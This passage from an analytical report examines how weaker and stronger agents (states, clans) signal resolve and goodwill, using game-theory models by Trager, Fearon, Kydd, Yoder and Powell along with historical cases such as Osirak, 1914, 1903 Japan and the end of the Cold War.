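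If war would cost a sender 0.5, staying quiet gives it 0.4, while a threat gives it 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × (0.3 − 0.5), or about 0.33, so it stays quiet. If war would cost it only 0.2, a threat gives it 0.43 and is worth making. This second sender is partly bluffing, since it would rather accept 0.4 than start a war worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But the least resolute senders don't dare to bluff, so the target still learns something from a threat.

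Before any message, the target thinks there is a 14% chance that the sender would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. (The costs of war that the article prints for the sender are too high for its own formulas, but a range from 0.015 to 0.615 reproduces these percentages.)

A weaker agent in the sender's position that kept quiet would lose what was in dispute, much like the state that left the island unclaimed. But silence shows a lack of resolve only if the stronger agent's likely reaction to a threat is moderate. If a threat will almost certainly make the stronger agent, the target, prepare, the most resolute senders prefer to attack without warning. In one version of Trager's example, a threat raises the target's estimate from 14% to 49%, but silence lowers it only to 13%.

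Trager suggests that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor might be an example of this. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defences instead of halting construction. He also shows that such silence can cause wars that a threat would have prevented, because some targets would have given way if they had known the sender was serious.

The evidence from 1876 supports Trager's explanation, but a single case can't show how often diplomacy works this way. Germany was also a great power whose help or hostility mattered to Russia, so a much weaker state might not have had the same influence.

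### What changes when one side is much stronger

A wide gap in power weakens the shared interest that made talk useful in the valley example. If resistance would hardly be a nuisance, the stronger state wants to leave the neighbour almost nothing, however strong the neighbour claims to be. The neighbour still wants a real share, so the two sides' preferences may be too far apart for talk to help.

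The arms-race model also assumes that both sides have something to fear. A much stronger country may lose little if its neighbour arms. If it also has little to gain from aggression, it can calm its neighbour by making its aims well known. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the spiral can't start if both sides know one side's preferences. In the example above, if everyone knows that one country's cost of building is above 0.025, there is an equilibrium in which that country and 99% of possible neighbours stay unarmed.

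But if the stronger country gains a lot by striking first, it may do so whatever the weaker one says, and Baliga and Sjöström exclude such cases from their result. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), they add that no message can persuade a frightened country to trust an opponent that is likely to be hostile. Their way of using talk should therefore work best when the weaker side could still do serious damage and neither side is likely to want a fight for its own sake.

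Trager's conditions partly hold here. A stronger agent can react in many ways that the weaker one would dislike, so threatening it is dangerous. But the stronger agent must also give way sometimes, because otherwise a threat only provokes a reaction and even resolute weaker agents will keep quiet. The size of a weaker agent's demand can show its resolve for similar reasons.

An invented example shows how this could help a weaker agent prove that it can defend itself. Suppose stronger agents exploit any neighbour they think is helpless, and the neighbour loses 2 points. If a neighbour says it can fight back, some stronger agents leave it alone, but others get scared and attack. In an attack, a neighbour that can fight back loses 3 points and a helpless one loses 10.

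If the chance of an attack is 0.4, an able neighbour that makes the claim loses 1.2 on average, and a helpless one loses 4. Able neighbours therefore make the claim and helpless ones accept exploitation, so the claim is believable. If the chance is only 0.1, helpless neighbours make the claim too, so it is no longer evidence of ability. If the chance is 0.8, nobody makes the claim, and silence no longer implies weakness. In this example, the stronger agent can learn from the claim whether a neighbour is able only if the chance of an attack is between 0.2 and about 0.67.

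Goodwill is harder to convey convincingly in words. If the stronger agent believes a promise of peace, a hostile agent gains at least as much as a benign one, since it can use the peace to prepare. Making the promise is also no riskier for a hostile agent than for a benign one, unless it leads the stronger agent to inspect. This fits Yoder's view that reassurance is harder than showing resolve.

Past restraint can supply some of the missing evidence. In the four-type example from the previous section, the probability after a quiet year was 0.3125 that the weaker agent was benign and able, and 0.0625 that it was hostile and able. Suppose the agent now convinces the stronger one that it can fight back, and that benign and hostile agents are equally ready to make this claim. The chance that it is hostile becomes 0.0625/0.375, or 0.17. This is below the 0.2 at which a preventive attack becomes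 worthwhile, and exploiting an able agent isn't worthwhile either.

If deterrence had kept every hostile agent quiet, the same claim would raise the chance to 0.5 and provoke a preventive attack. Even at 0.17, helpless agents would copy the claim unless some stronger agents had more to lose from a hostile neighbour and were still frightened enough to attack.

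## Which actions show goodwill, and what do they cost the weaker agent?

A hostile clan can promise peace as easily as a benign one. To earn the kingdom's trust, a benign clan has to do something that a hostile clan would find too expensive to copy, such as giving up its weapons. The gesture separates the two types if

cost to a benign agent < value of the stronger agent's trust < cost to a hostile agent

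Suppose the kingdom's trust is worth 3 to any clan, because the kingdom opens its markets to clans it trusts. A benign clan loses 1 by disarming, since it had little use for its weapons. A hostile clan loses 5, because it also gives up the raids it was planning. With the value of trust included, a benign clan ends up 2 ahead by disarming and a hostile one would end up 2 behind. Only benign clans disarm, so the kingdom can trust any clan that does.

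Now suppose there are bandits in the hills, and a clan without weapons can expect to lose another 2.5 to them. A benign clan now loses 3.5 by disarming, and a hostile one loses 7.5. Trust is still worth only 3, so even the benign clans keep their weapons, and the kingdom learns nothing about which clans are hostile. If the kingdom has forgotten about the bandits, it will expect every benign clan to disarm and will mistake the ones that don't for enemies.

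If the kingdom made its trust worth 5, benign clans would disarm again and hostile ones still wouldn't. At 8, every clan would disarm, so disarming would no longer show goodwill. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* models the same tension. A receiver that readily rewards cooperation gives hostile senders a strong reason to cooperate, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of goodwill. A less responsive receiver learns more, but misses out on cooperation from hostile senders in the meantime.

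The kingdom's trust may also be worth more to a hostile clan than to a benign one, because a kingdom that has relaxed is easier to rob. If trust were worth 6 to hostile clans in the version without bandits, they would accept the loss of 5 to look benign. A clan that never had weapons can't send this signal, however friendly it is.

The same condition applies to signals of resolve, and a signal that fails it can still help. In Slantchev's escalation game from earlier, a challenger gains 10 if the defender gives in. Slantchev adds a cost of escalating, such as the expense of mobilising troops, which is 5 for tough challengers and 11 for weak ones. Weak challengers then don't escalate even if they are sure the defender will give in. If their cost is only 7, they still bluff a quarter of the time when tough and weak challengers are equally common. But a successful bluff now gains them only 3,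 so the defender can limit bluffing by resisting 15% of the time instead of 50%. The chance of war falls from 25% to 7.5%.

### How large should the gesture be?

The clan that fears bandits might give up only half its weapons. If that halves both costs, to 1.75 and 3.75, and still earns trust worth 3, the gesture separates the types again. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this kind of adjustment. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd also uses this theory in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

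In the model, two players are each either benign or hostile, and each knows only its own type. They meet twice, perhaps over a trade treaty and then over a security treaty. At each meeting, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. After the first meeting, each sees what the other did and revises its estimate of the other's type.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains the model with simple payoffs. In the second round, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a benign player and 1 to a hostile one. Defecting while the other player cooperates is worth 1 to a benign player and 2 to a hostile one. A player of either type loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects, and both get 0 if both defect. The first-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by s, the importance of the first round.

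In the second round, hostile players always defect, and benign players cooperate only if they think the other player is more likely to be benign than hostile. If each player starts out giving the other a one in three chance of being benign, benign players will cooperate in the second round only if something in the first persuades them that the other is probably benign. The table shows each type's average total over both rounds, assuming that the other player cooperates in the first round only if it is benign, and that benign players trust anyone who cooperated in that round.

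| Importance of the first round (s) | Benign player cooperates first | Benign player defects first | Hostile player cooperates first | Hostile player defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When s is 0.2, a hostile player gains by pretending to be benign, because it gives up little in the first round and can cheat a trusting partner in the second. When s is 3, even a benign player defects, because the first round is too important to risk. When s is 1, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, so two benign players learn each other's types and cooperate again in the second.

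More generally, let t be the starting chance that the other player is benign. If t is below one half, the first round separates the types when

2t < s < 2t / (1 − 2t)

Kydd found that some size of gesture works however little the players trust each other, but Yoder and Haynes note that the range of sizes that work shrinks as trust falls. When t is one third, s must lie between 0.67 and 2. When t is 0.1, the range is 0.2 to 0.25, and when t is 0.01, it is 0.0200 to 0.0204. People in real disputes can rarely choose the stakes that precisely.

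High trust can also prevent players from learning each other's type. If t is above one half and the first round is unimportant, benign players will cooperate in the second round even if they learned nothing about the other player's type from its cooperation in the first. Hostile players therefore cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. There is also an equilibrium at every level of trust in which everyone defects in both rounds. Kydd sets it aside because players who trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on defection when both would do better by cooperating.

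Both players in this example lose the same amount if cheated. Suppose instead that the weaker player loses 4 and the stronger one still loses 1, and each again thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is benign. The first round then distinguishes benign from hostile weaker players only if its size, s, is between about 0.22 and 0.29, but it distinguishes benign from hostile stronger players only if s is between 0.67 and 2. A first round small enough for a benign weaker player to risk is so small that a hostile stronger player would cooperate in it to appear benign. The two sides may therefore need gestures of different sizes, with the stronger one putting more at stake.

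### Paying now or paying for a broken promise

A sender can also choose when to bear the cost of its signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways. A leader who sinks costs bears them immediately, whatever happens afterwards, for example by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands bears a cost only after failing to keep a commitment, for example because voters punish leaders who break public promises, so an honest leader who ties hands never bears it.

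In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so makes war more likely. He admits that the absence of bluffing is a puzzle, because the reasoning behind it doesn't seem to work in every real case.

Tying hands can also change what the sender will do later. In one of Slantchev's examples, a weak challenger loses 10 by backing down and 12 by fighting, so it backs down when the defender resists. If it first makes a public promise and would lose another 6 by breaking it, it would lose 16 by backing down, so it prefers to fight. Money already spent on mobilisation would not have this effect, because the challenger can't get it back either way.

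A clan could use the same method to show that it will keep the peace. Suppose it leaves treasure worth 6 with an abbey that both sides trust, and the abbey hands the treasure to the kingdom if the clan raids. A benign clan loses nothing in the end. A hostile clan that would gain 2 from a raid might make the deposit too, but it would then have no reason to raid. The kingdom is safe as long as the abbey is reliable and no raid is worth more than 6, though it still hasn't learned what the clan wants.

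Pure examples of either method are rare. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the other side does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs fall due at once, but the sender can recover some of them by carrying out its threat or promise. Quek notes that a sender may be able to end instalment costs early. This matters for disarmament because much of its cost is the danger of staying unarmed year after year. If the clan can quietly rearm next spring, the kingdom should credit it with accepting only a few months of danger.

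### Why showing goodwill costs honest senders more

Yoder uses Fearon's distinction to explain why reassurance is usually harder than showing resolve. A state that means its threats can often prove it with little or no sacrifice, but a state that means no harm usually has to give something up to prove that. The more it has to give up, the less likely it is to send the signal. Yoder reviews the gestures that scholars have suggested as signs of goodwill and finds that each can require a large sacrifice from a benign state.

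| Gesture | Why a hostile state would dislike it | What it can cost a benign state |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting its forces | It loses the means to attack | Weaker defences against everyone else |
| Leaving an easy target alone | It gives up the prize | Resources that would have made it safer |
| Accepting arms limits or trade ties that favour the other side | It becomes less able to exploit the other side | More exposure to exploitation |
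| Buying only defensive weapons | It can't use them to expand | Less protection for its money, if offensive weapons are more efficient |
| Helping to pay for the other side's international order | It supports rules it wants to change | Expenses that a richer state might have covered |

The second row is the kind of restraint this report is about. A weaker agent that leaves an easy target alone may not want to harm anyone, but it still gives up land or money that could have protected it from a third party.

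Choosing gestures that require less sacrifice doesn't solve the problem. If defensive weapons are more efficient than offensive ones, a benign state loses nothing by buying only defensive weapons, but most hostile states will buy them too. Observers also often can't tell whether a period's leading weapons are offensive or defensive.

Support for an international order is also hard to read because a state that withholds it may either oppose the order or be content to let others maintain it. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain upheld a liberal trading order, and Britain couldn't easily tell which was the American motive.

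Showing resolve is easier for a state that is actually resolved. If it deploys more troops, it can use them if war comes and so recover some of the cost, whereas a bluffing state pays for troops it doesn't intend to use. A leader who means to carry out a public threat also loses nothing by making it. Yoder adds Fearon's argument that a half-hearted commitment looks weak because a resolved leader can safely make the strongest one possible. A bluffer therefore has to risk the full penalty for backing down or reveal that it is bluffing.

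Public promises of peace don't work as well. Voters often dislike concessions to a rival, so they may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to make one. Yoder cites experiments in which the political penalty for breaking an assurance was smaller than for breaking a threat, or didn't appear at all. Kydd suggested that a leader could publicly adopt a pacifist ideology, but this would limit how the country could deal with hostile third parties. Reassurance may also have to last for decades, and later leaders may feel little obligation to keep a promise they didn't make.

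Yoder bases this comparison on the signals that scholars have described, and he acknowledges that only evidence from actual cases can show how often states use each kind. The difference might be smaller when the gap in power is very wide. A tiny state whose army couldn't stop anyone would lose little safety by disbanding it. But a hostile state with the same army would also lose little, so disbanding it would reveal little about whether a state is hostile.

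### Which issue explains the behaviour?

A gesture can be hard to interpret, even when the sender gives up a lot to make it, if the receiver doesn't know what the sender cares about. Yoder points out that two states can have compatible goals on one issue and incompatible goals on another, and the receiver mainly wants to know the sender's goals on the issues it cares about most itself. If the receiver doesn't know the sender's priorities, it may learn about the sender's goals on less important issues instead.

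Suppose a stronger state cares most about a shipping lane and thinks its weaker neighbour is equally likely to be benign or hostile. A benign neighbour would always leave the lane alone. A hostile one would do so only 20% of the time if the lane were also its main concern, but 90% of the time if its main concern were an inland border, because it would need its forces there. If the neighbour leaves the lane alone, the chance that it is benign rises to 83% if the stronger state knows the neighbour cares most about the lane, but only to 53% if it knows the neighbour cares most about the border. If the stronger state thinks the two priorities are equally likely, the chance rises to 65%.

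Hostile acts can be just as ambiguous. Yoder lists four reasons why China might want control of the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. If China mainly wants the resources, or sees the islands as part of the nation, the United States can learn little from its behaviour about whether their goals conflict. If China wants to control shipping, it threatens something the United States considers vital.

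A hostile state will prefer to give the less alarming explanation of its actions. In the 1930s Nazi Germany told the Allies that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans, which made its aggression look limited. But a claim to have limited aims can be true. In the nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to the Americans than to the British. Once the United States had won those disputes, the two countries had largely compatible goals on the broader issues they both cared about.

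States that bargain openly have more reason to be honest about their priorities. Yoder cites Trager's model of two states bargaining over two issues at once. By saying that one issue matters more, a state gives up its chance of winning concessions on the other, so its statement is believable even without any action to back it up. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible.

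A weaker agent can't use this method as easily to reassure a stronger one. It can say that it cares about its own border and has no interest in the shipping lane, but a hostile agent with plans for the lane would say the same.

### Can states know each other's intentions?

These difficulties underlie a long dispute. Offensive realists, who argue that states have to compete for power because no world government protects them, think friendly gestures almost never work. Yoder and Haynes call the realists' argument a "Goldilocks problem". A convincing gesture is too dangerous even for benign states when states are frightened, but it is safe enough for hostile states to copy when exploitation is difficult or unlikely.

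Rosato makes a strong case for pessimism. He argues that because intentions are inscrutable, rivals will keep competing however friendly they look. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he examines apparent counterexamples, including British-American relations from 1895 to 1906 and Soviet-American relations from 1985 to 1990. He argues that in each case the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other and continued to compete for security.

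Kydd's model is the optimists' best answer to the Goldilocks problem. Both types lose if the other side exploits their cooperation, but only hostile types also give up the gains of exploiting the other side. Benign types are therefore always somewhat more willing to cooperate, so there must be a level of risk that they will accept and hostile types won't. The pessimists can reply that this level may be hard to find, especially when trust is low, and that states often can't choose the stakes because events determine them.

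Charles Glaser, another optimist, argues that gambling on cooperation can be safer than refusing to trust, because a state that arms against a possible enemy may start an arms spiral with a benign neighbour. *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is a direct response to Rosato's article.

The payoffs in Kydd's model show when Glaser's argument holds. A benign player that sees a 0.6 chance that the other is benign, and a 0.4 chance of being cheated, averages 0.8 by cooperating in the second round and 0.6 by defecting. But if it would lose 10 instead of 1 by being cheated, as it might if the other side could conquer it, cooperating is better only when the chance that the other is benign exceeds 0.91.

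Optimists also argue that many weak clues can add up to strong evidence, but *Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's book, disputes this. As with the clan's ten quiet years, the clues add up only if each one is a new test of hostile states. If hostile states would pass every test for the same reason, such as fear of the stronger agent, the later tests add little evidence.

The end of the Cold War is the hardest case to settle. Kydd sees it as a success for costly gestures. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took dramatic and often unilateral steps to withdraw from Europe that an expansionist leader would not have taken, and these steps eventually convinced even very suspicious observers. Rosato emphasises the mistrust that remained between the Soviet and American governments in those years. Both could be right, because a gesture can greatly reduce suspicion without removing it.

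Yoder and Haynes take a middle position. They argue that a rational state can't assume the worst after seeing a gesture that hostile states would be less likely to make. When they tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, medium-sized gestures worked best, as the model predicts, but benign players cooperated much less often than they should have. Many people might therefore behave pessimistically even if it is a mistake to do so.

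Rosato's argument also concerns great powers, which can do each other enormous harm. A much stronger agent may need less certainty about a weaker one. Suppose each agent gains 1 if it cooperates and the other has goodwill. If the stronger agent would lose only 1 to a hostile weaker agent, better than even odds of goodwill are enough for it to cooperate. If the weaker agent would lose 10 by misjudging the stronger one, it needs odds of more than ten to one.

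## When does the stronger agent gain by demanding more?

A stronger agent that no longer fears its neighbour may still want some of what the neighbour has. The more land it demands, the more likely the neighbour is to fight. How much it can demand without provoking a war depends on how much a war would hurt the neighbour, which usually only the neighbour knows.

### Why a peaceful deal should exist

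Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) uses this example to argue that there is nearly always a deal both sides prefer to war, because fighting destroys value. If the first side would win with probability p, and fighting would destroy value worth c₁ to the first side and c₂ to the second, then both prefer any split of a good worth 1 that gives the first side more than p − c₁ and less than p + c₂. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range, and the approach the bargaining model of war.

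The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide what they want. Some things, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but states can often add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The sides can also use lotteries, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out building contracts.

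On this view, rational states fight for one of two main reasons. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, especially when the balance of power is shifting, or each may know something the other doesn't and have a motive to lie about it. In the $100 example, if each person is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight and no split can satisfy both. Sharing what they know would correct the mistake, but each has a motive to lie to get a better deal, so neither can take the other's word.

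### An ultimatum to a neighbour with a hidden cost of war

Suppose a stronger agent and its weaker neighbour dispute a good worth 1. The stronger agent would win a war with probability 0.7 and suffer losses of 0.1 from fighting, so war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to it. The neighbour's losses from fighting would be 0.05 if it is tough and 0.25 if it is soft. A tough neighbour expects 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 from a war, so it accepts any share of at least 0.25. A soft neighbour expects only 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so it accepts any share of at least 0.05.

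The stronger agent makes one final offer, and the neighbour accepts it or fights. Only two offers make sense, 0.05 and 0.25, because anything in between gives a soft neighbour more than it needs and still leads a tough one to fight. The table shows what the stronger agent gets from each.

| Offer | Against a soft neighbour | Against a tough neighbour | Average if the chance of soft is 0.4 | Average if the chance of soft is 0.6 |
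|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: leave the neighbour 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Harsh: leave the neighbour 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60, after a war | 0.74 | 0.81 |

If s is the chance that the neighbour is soft, the harsh offer gives the stronger agent 0.95s + 0.6(1 − s) on average. This exceeds 0.75 when s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Powell (2006), a political scientist who models bargaining and war, calls this a risk-return trade-off, in which a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side making it.

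Restraint can push the stronger agent over this threshold. Suppose it at first thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the neighbour is soft, so it plans to make the safe offer. Tough neighbours contest a border post five times in nine, and soft ones never do. If the stronger agent sees the neighbour leave the post alone, the chance that the neighbour is soft rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9) = 0.6. The stronger agent now makes the harsh offer, which has a 0.4 chance of starting a war.

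Before the quiet spell there would have been no war. After it, the stronger agent gains 0.06 on average by demanding more. Soft neighbours lose 0.2 each, while tough neighbours still get 0.25 but have to fight for it. By the stronger agent's estimate, the neighbour loses 0.12 on average. Half of that goes to the stronger agent, and war destroys the other half.

The neighbour's goodwill plays no part in this calculation, so a stronger agent that mistakes peacefulness for softness will demand too much.

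The threshold also depends on k, the cost of war to the stronger agent. The harsh offer is the better choice when s is above (0.05 + k) / (0.25 + k). If k is 0.02, the stronger agent makes the harsh offer once s passes 0.26, so it wouldn't have waited for the neighbour to show restraint. If k is above 0.25, it wouldn't make the harsh offer even with a 0.6 chance that the neighbour is soft.

Fearon proves a similar result for a neighbour whose cost of war can take any value in a continuous range. If the stronger agent's own cost is low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term* points out that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the example, the harsh offer ends peacefully six times in ten, and the stronger agent cannot tell those cases in advance from the four that end in war.

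### Why a warning may not help

A tough neighbour could announce that it will fight, but so could a soft one. Fearon shows that in this kind of ultimatum the stronger side will generally make the same demand whatever its neighbour says.

German leaders reasoned this way in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The German Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect.

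Russia itself had misjudged an opponent a decade earlier. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers thought a war in Asia would divert resources from more important places, but they refused to make real concessions because they didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan attacked in 1904. As in the example, the stronger side demanded too much of an opponent that was willing to fight. But the Russians had misjudged Japan's chances of winning, whereas the stronger agent in the example is unsure only of how much fighting would harm its neighbour.

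During a crisis, leaders may correct mistakes about an opponent's resolve more easily than mistakes about its strength. Fearon says that leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but he knows of no clear case of leaders taking an opponent's firmness as evidence that their own side was less likely to win a war. If leaders interpret restraint in the same way, a neighbour's restraint will mostly affect their estimate of its resolve, which is the estimate that matters in the ultimatum.

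### The gap between power and benefits

The threshold formula doesn't depend on the stronger agent's chance of winning. If that chance falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the stronger agent has to leave either type of neighbour 0.1 more, and it also expects 0.1 less from a war. All its payoffs fall equally, so the harsh offer is as tempting as before. The formula changes only when the stronger agent is so dominant that a soft neighbour would give up everything. If the stronger agent is almost certain to win, even a tough neighbour will surrender the whole good without a war.

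This bears on an old dispute about whether peace is safer when power is equal or when one side dominates. A much weaker state would be foolish to fight, as those who favour dominance say, but a dominant state will also ask for more, as those who favour equality say. In the ultimatum, these two effects cancel.

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) changes the rules of the negotiation and gets a different answer. In the ultimatum, the stronger agent in effect seizes what it wants, and the neighbour must fight to get it back. In Powell's model, each side keeps what it has until they agree on a new division or one of them attacks. They take turns making offers for as long as they like, and neither knows how much war would harm the other.

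A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its current share. If neither state is dissatisfied, neither can make a believable threat, so nothing changes. If one is dissatisfied, the other has to decide how much to concede. They can't both be dissatisfied if they agree on the odds of winning, because war would leave them with less in total than they already have.

The danger therefore depends on the gap between a state's chance of winning and the share it already holds. In Powell's main example, each side thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the gap is d, the chance of war is d − d² when d is at most one half and 25% when d is larger.

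| One side's chance of winning | Share it already holds | Gap | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% |

Two sides with very unequal power can be at peace if the stronger already has nearly everything, and two equally powerful sides can be in danger of war if one has much more than the other. The exact chance of war depends on what each side believes about the other's costs. But whatever they believe, that chance is zero when each side's share matches its power, as long as neither side likes gambling.

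Statistical studies had produced conflicting results on whether equality or dominance was more peaceful. Powell suggests this may be because they didn't account for who already held what. He admits that nobody had a good way to measure how satisfied a state was, so his explanation remained untested. He models only two states and assumes that gaining territory doesn't make a state stronger.

The gap between what a weaker neighbour holds and what it could win by fighting also affects what its restraint means. If the neighbour already holds more than it could win, the stronger agent should expect restraint and learn little from it. Restraint is better evidence that war would do the neighbour serious harm when the neighbour holds much less than it could win.

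### What changes when the weaker side can make counter-offers

Suppose the stronger agent from the ultimatum already holds 0.65 of the good and can't take more without attacking. War is worth only 0.6 to it, so even a soft neighbour can safely refuse any demand. If the stronger agent holds only 0.5, its threat to attack is believable. But a neighbour that knows war is worth 0.6 to the stronger agent can offer exactly that and keep 0.4, compared with at most 0.25 in the ultimatum.

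In practice, the neighbour won't know exactly what war is worth to the stronger agent, so it has to gamble. In Powell's example, the stronger agent holds half the good, would win a war with probability 0.7, and has a cost of war that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A neighbour whose own cost is below 0.6 does best to concede nothing and accept a one in five chance of attack. Neighbours with more to lose from war make concessions. A weaker agent that stays quiet and gives up nothing may therefore be taking a calculated risk.

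Being able to refuse helps a neighbour that is happy with its current share, but does much less for one that wants more. Suppose the stronger agent holds 0.9, and the costs and odds are the same as in the ultimatum. A tough neighbour would rather fight for 0.25 than keep 0.1, but a soft one would rather keep 0.1.

If the stronger agent concedes enough to satisfy a tough neighbour, it keeps 0.75. If it concedes nothing, it keeps 0.9 against a soft neighbour and gets 0.6 from a war with a tough one. Conceding nothing is better when the chance that the neighbour is soft is above one half. Restraint that raises this chance from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore still creates a 0.4 chance of war, this time because the stronger agent chooses to concede nothing. A soft neighbour keeps 0.1, compared with 0.05 in the ultimatum.

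Powell shows why a tough neighbour cannot prevent this war by replying that it wants 0.25. The stronger agent will never concede more than it would take to satisfy the toughest neighbour that might send such a reply. That neighbour would therefore get no more from negotiating than from fighting, and it would have to live with its small share during the talks, so it does better to attack at once. Only neighbours that prefer their current share to war are left to make counter-offers, and the stronger agent, knowing this, concedes nothing to them.

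In this model, a dissatisfied neighbour either accepts the current offer or fights, just as it would after an ultimatum. Its willingness to keep talking suggests that it won't fight. Real states do make counter-offers before wars, as Japan did in 1903, so the model leaves out some reasons for negotiating. But it does show that a weaker agent risks seeming unwilling to fight if it answers every demand with another polite proposal.

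### Why offer a compromise that looks weak?

An offer to settle for less can also make a state look weak. In 1870, during its war with Prussia, France said privately that it was willing to make a range of concessions. The British ambassador concluded that France would yield almost anything except territory.

*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) explains why states make limited demands even though this suggests that they might accept still less. A state that demands everything may get nothing, while a smaller demand is more likely to succeed. A state that would be content with the smaller gain may therefore ask for only that.

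In an invented example based on Trager's model, a weaker state and a stronger one are negotiating over a valley. The weaker state could end up with a small share (0.1), a middle share (0.3) or a large one (0.5), and it may be one of three types. A soft state values war at 0.05, so it would accept the small share to avoid war. A tough state values war at 0.25, so it would accept the middle share but not the small one. A determined state also values war at 0.25, but it wants a fort that lies only in the large share. It values the middle share at just 0.2 and would fight rather than accept it.

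The weaker state first says which share it needs. If it asks for the middle share, 60% of stronger states agree. If it asks for the large share, only 5% agree, and the rest offer the small share and expect a war. The table shows the average result for each type of weaker state.

| Type of weaker state | Ask for the middle share | Ask for the large share |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Tough | 0.28 | 0.26 |
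| Determined | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Soft and tough states ask for the middle share, and determined ones ask for the large share. If the stronger state initially thinks that 20% of weaker states are soft, 60% tough and 20% determined, a request for the middle share raises the probability that the weaker state is soft to 25%. The request makes the weaker state look a little weaker but gives it a much better chance of getting something it wants. A request for the large share proves that the weaker state is determined, even though a state loses nothing by making it.

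Trager identifies two conditions for demands to reveal anything. A larger demand must be less likely to succeed, even when the other side believes it, and both sides must gain something from a peaceful deal. The ultimatum fails the second condition. A tough neighbour gets 0.25 whether it fights or accepts the safe offer, so it gains nothing by convincing the stronger agent that it is tough. In the valley, a tough state does gain from peace, because it gets 0.3 from a compromise and only 0.25 from war.

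Trager thinks both sides usually gain from a deal. Many deals need both sides to act, for instance by pulling troops back from a border together, so neither can dictate the terms. After the Cuban missile crisis, American officials were very relieved that the Soviet Union had removed its missiles, although they had been willing to attack Cuba. The officials would have had no reason for relief if the Soviet Union had kept all the gains from avoiding war.

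The stronger side reveals its resolve in the same way. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which would have forced Iraq to abandon much of its equipment. Iraq was much less likely to accept the shorter deadline, so the demand made sense only if the United States cared a great deal about weakening the Iraqi army. In Trager's view, Iraq could therefore infer that the Americans would fight to enforce it. Iraq still refused, and the ground war went ahead.

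Trager's model allows pairs of states so determined that no available deal would satisfy both. Fearon's argument rules this out when states can divide the good freely, but Trager thinks real negotiators often have only a few practical options and don't know whether any of them would satisfy both sides. He also shows that requests can reveal resolve when the good is fully divisible, as long as the two conditions hold. His historical cases show that diplomats draw conclusions from the size of a demand, but they don't show how often those conclusions are right.

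A weaker state has the most trouble offering a compromise when the stronger side already suspects weakness. Most of the stronger states in the valley get 0.6 from war, 0.7 from conceding the middle share and 0.9 if the weaker state accepts the small one. They concede the middle share only if the chance that the weaker state is soft is below one third. Suppose a long quiet spell has convinced the stronger side that 40% of weaker states are soft, 40% tough and 20% determined. If only soft and tough states request the middle share, a state that requests it has a 50% chance of being soft, so most stronger states offer only the small share, and tough states fight. Soft and tough states then do better by claiming to need the large share, so the stronger side can no longer tell from the request which states are determined.

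## Can a party that holds back be stronger than it looks?

When the tough states in the valley asked for a compromise, they looked a little weaker than they were, and they accepted this to get a deal. A state that expects to fight may want to look weak. By the autumn of 1950, American forces had routed the North Korean army, and American leaders had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, as they had planned, or go on and unite Korea by force. They were mainly unsure whether China would intervene.

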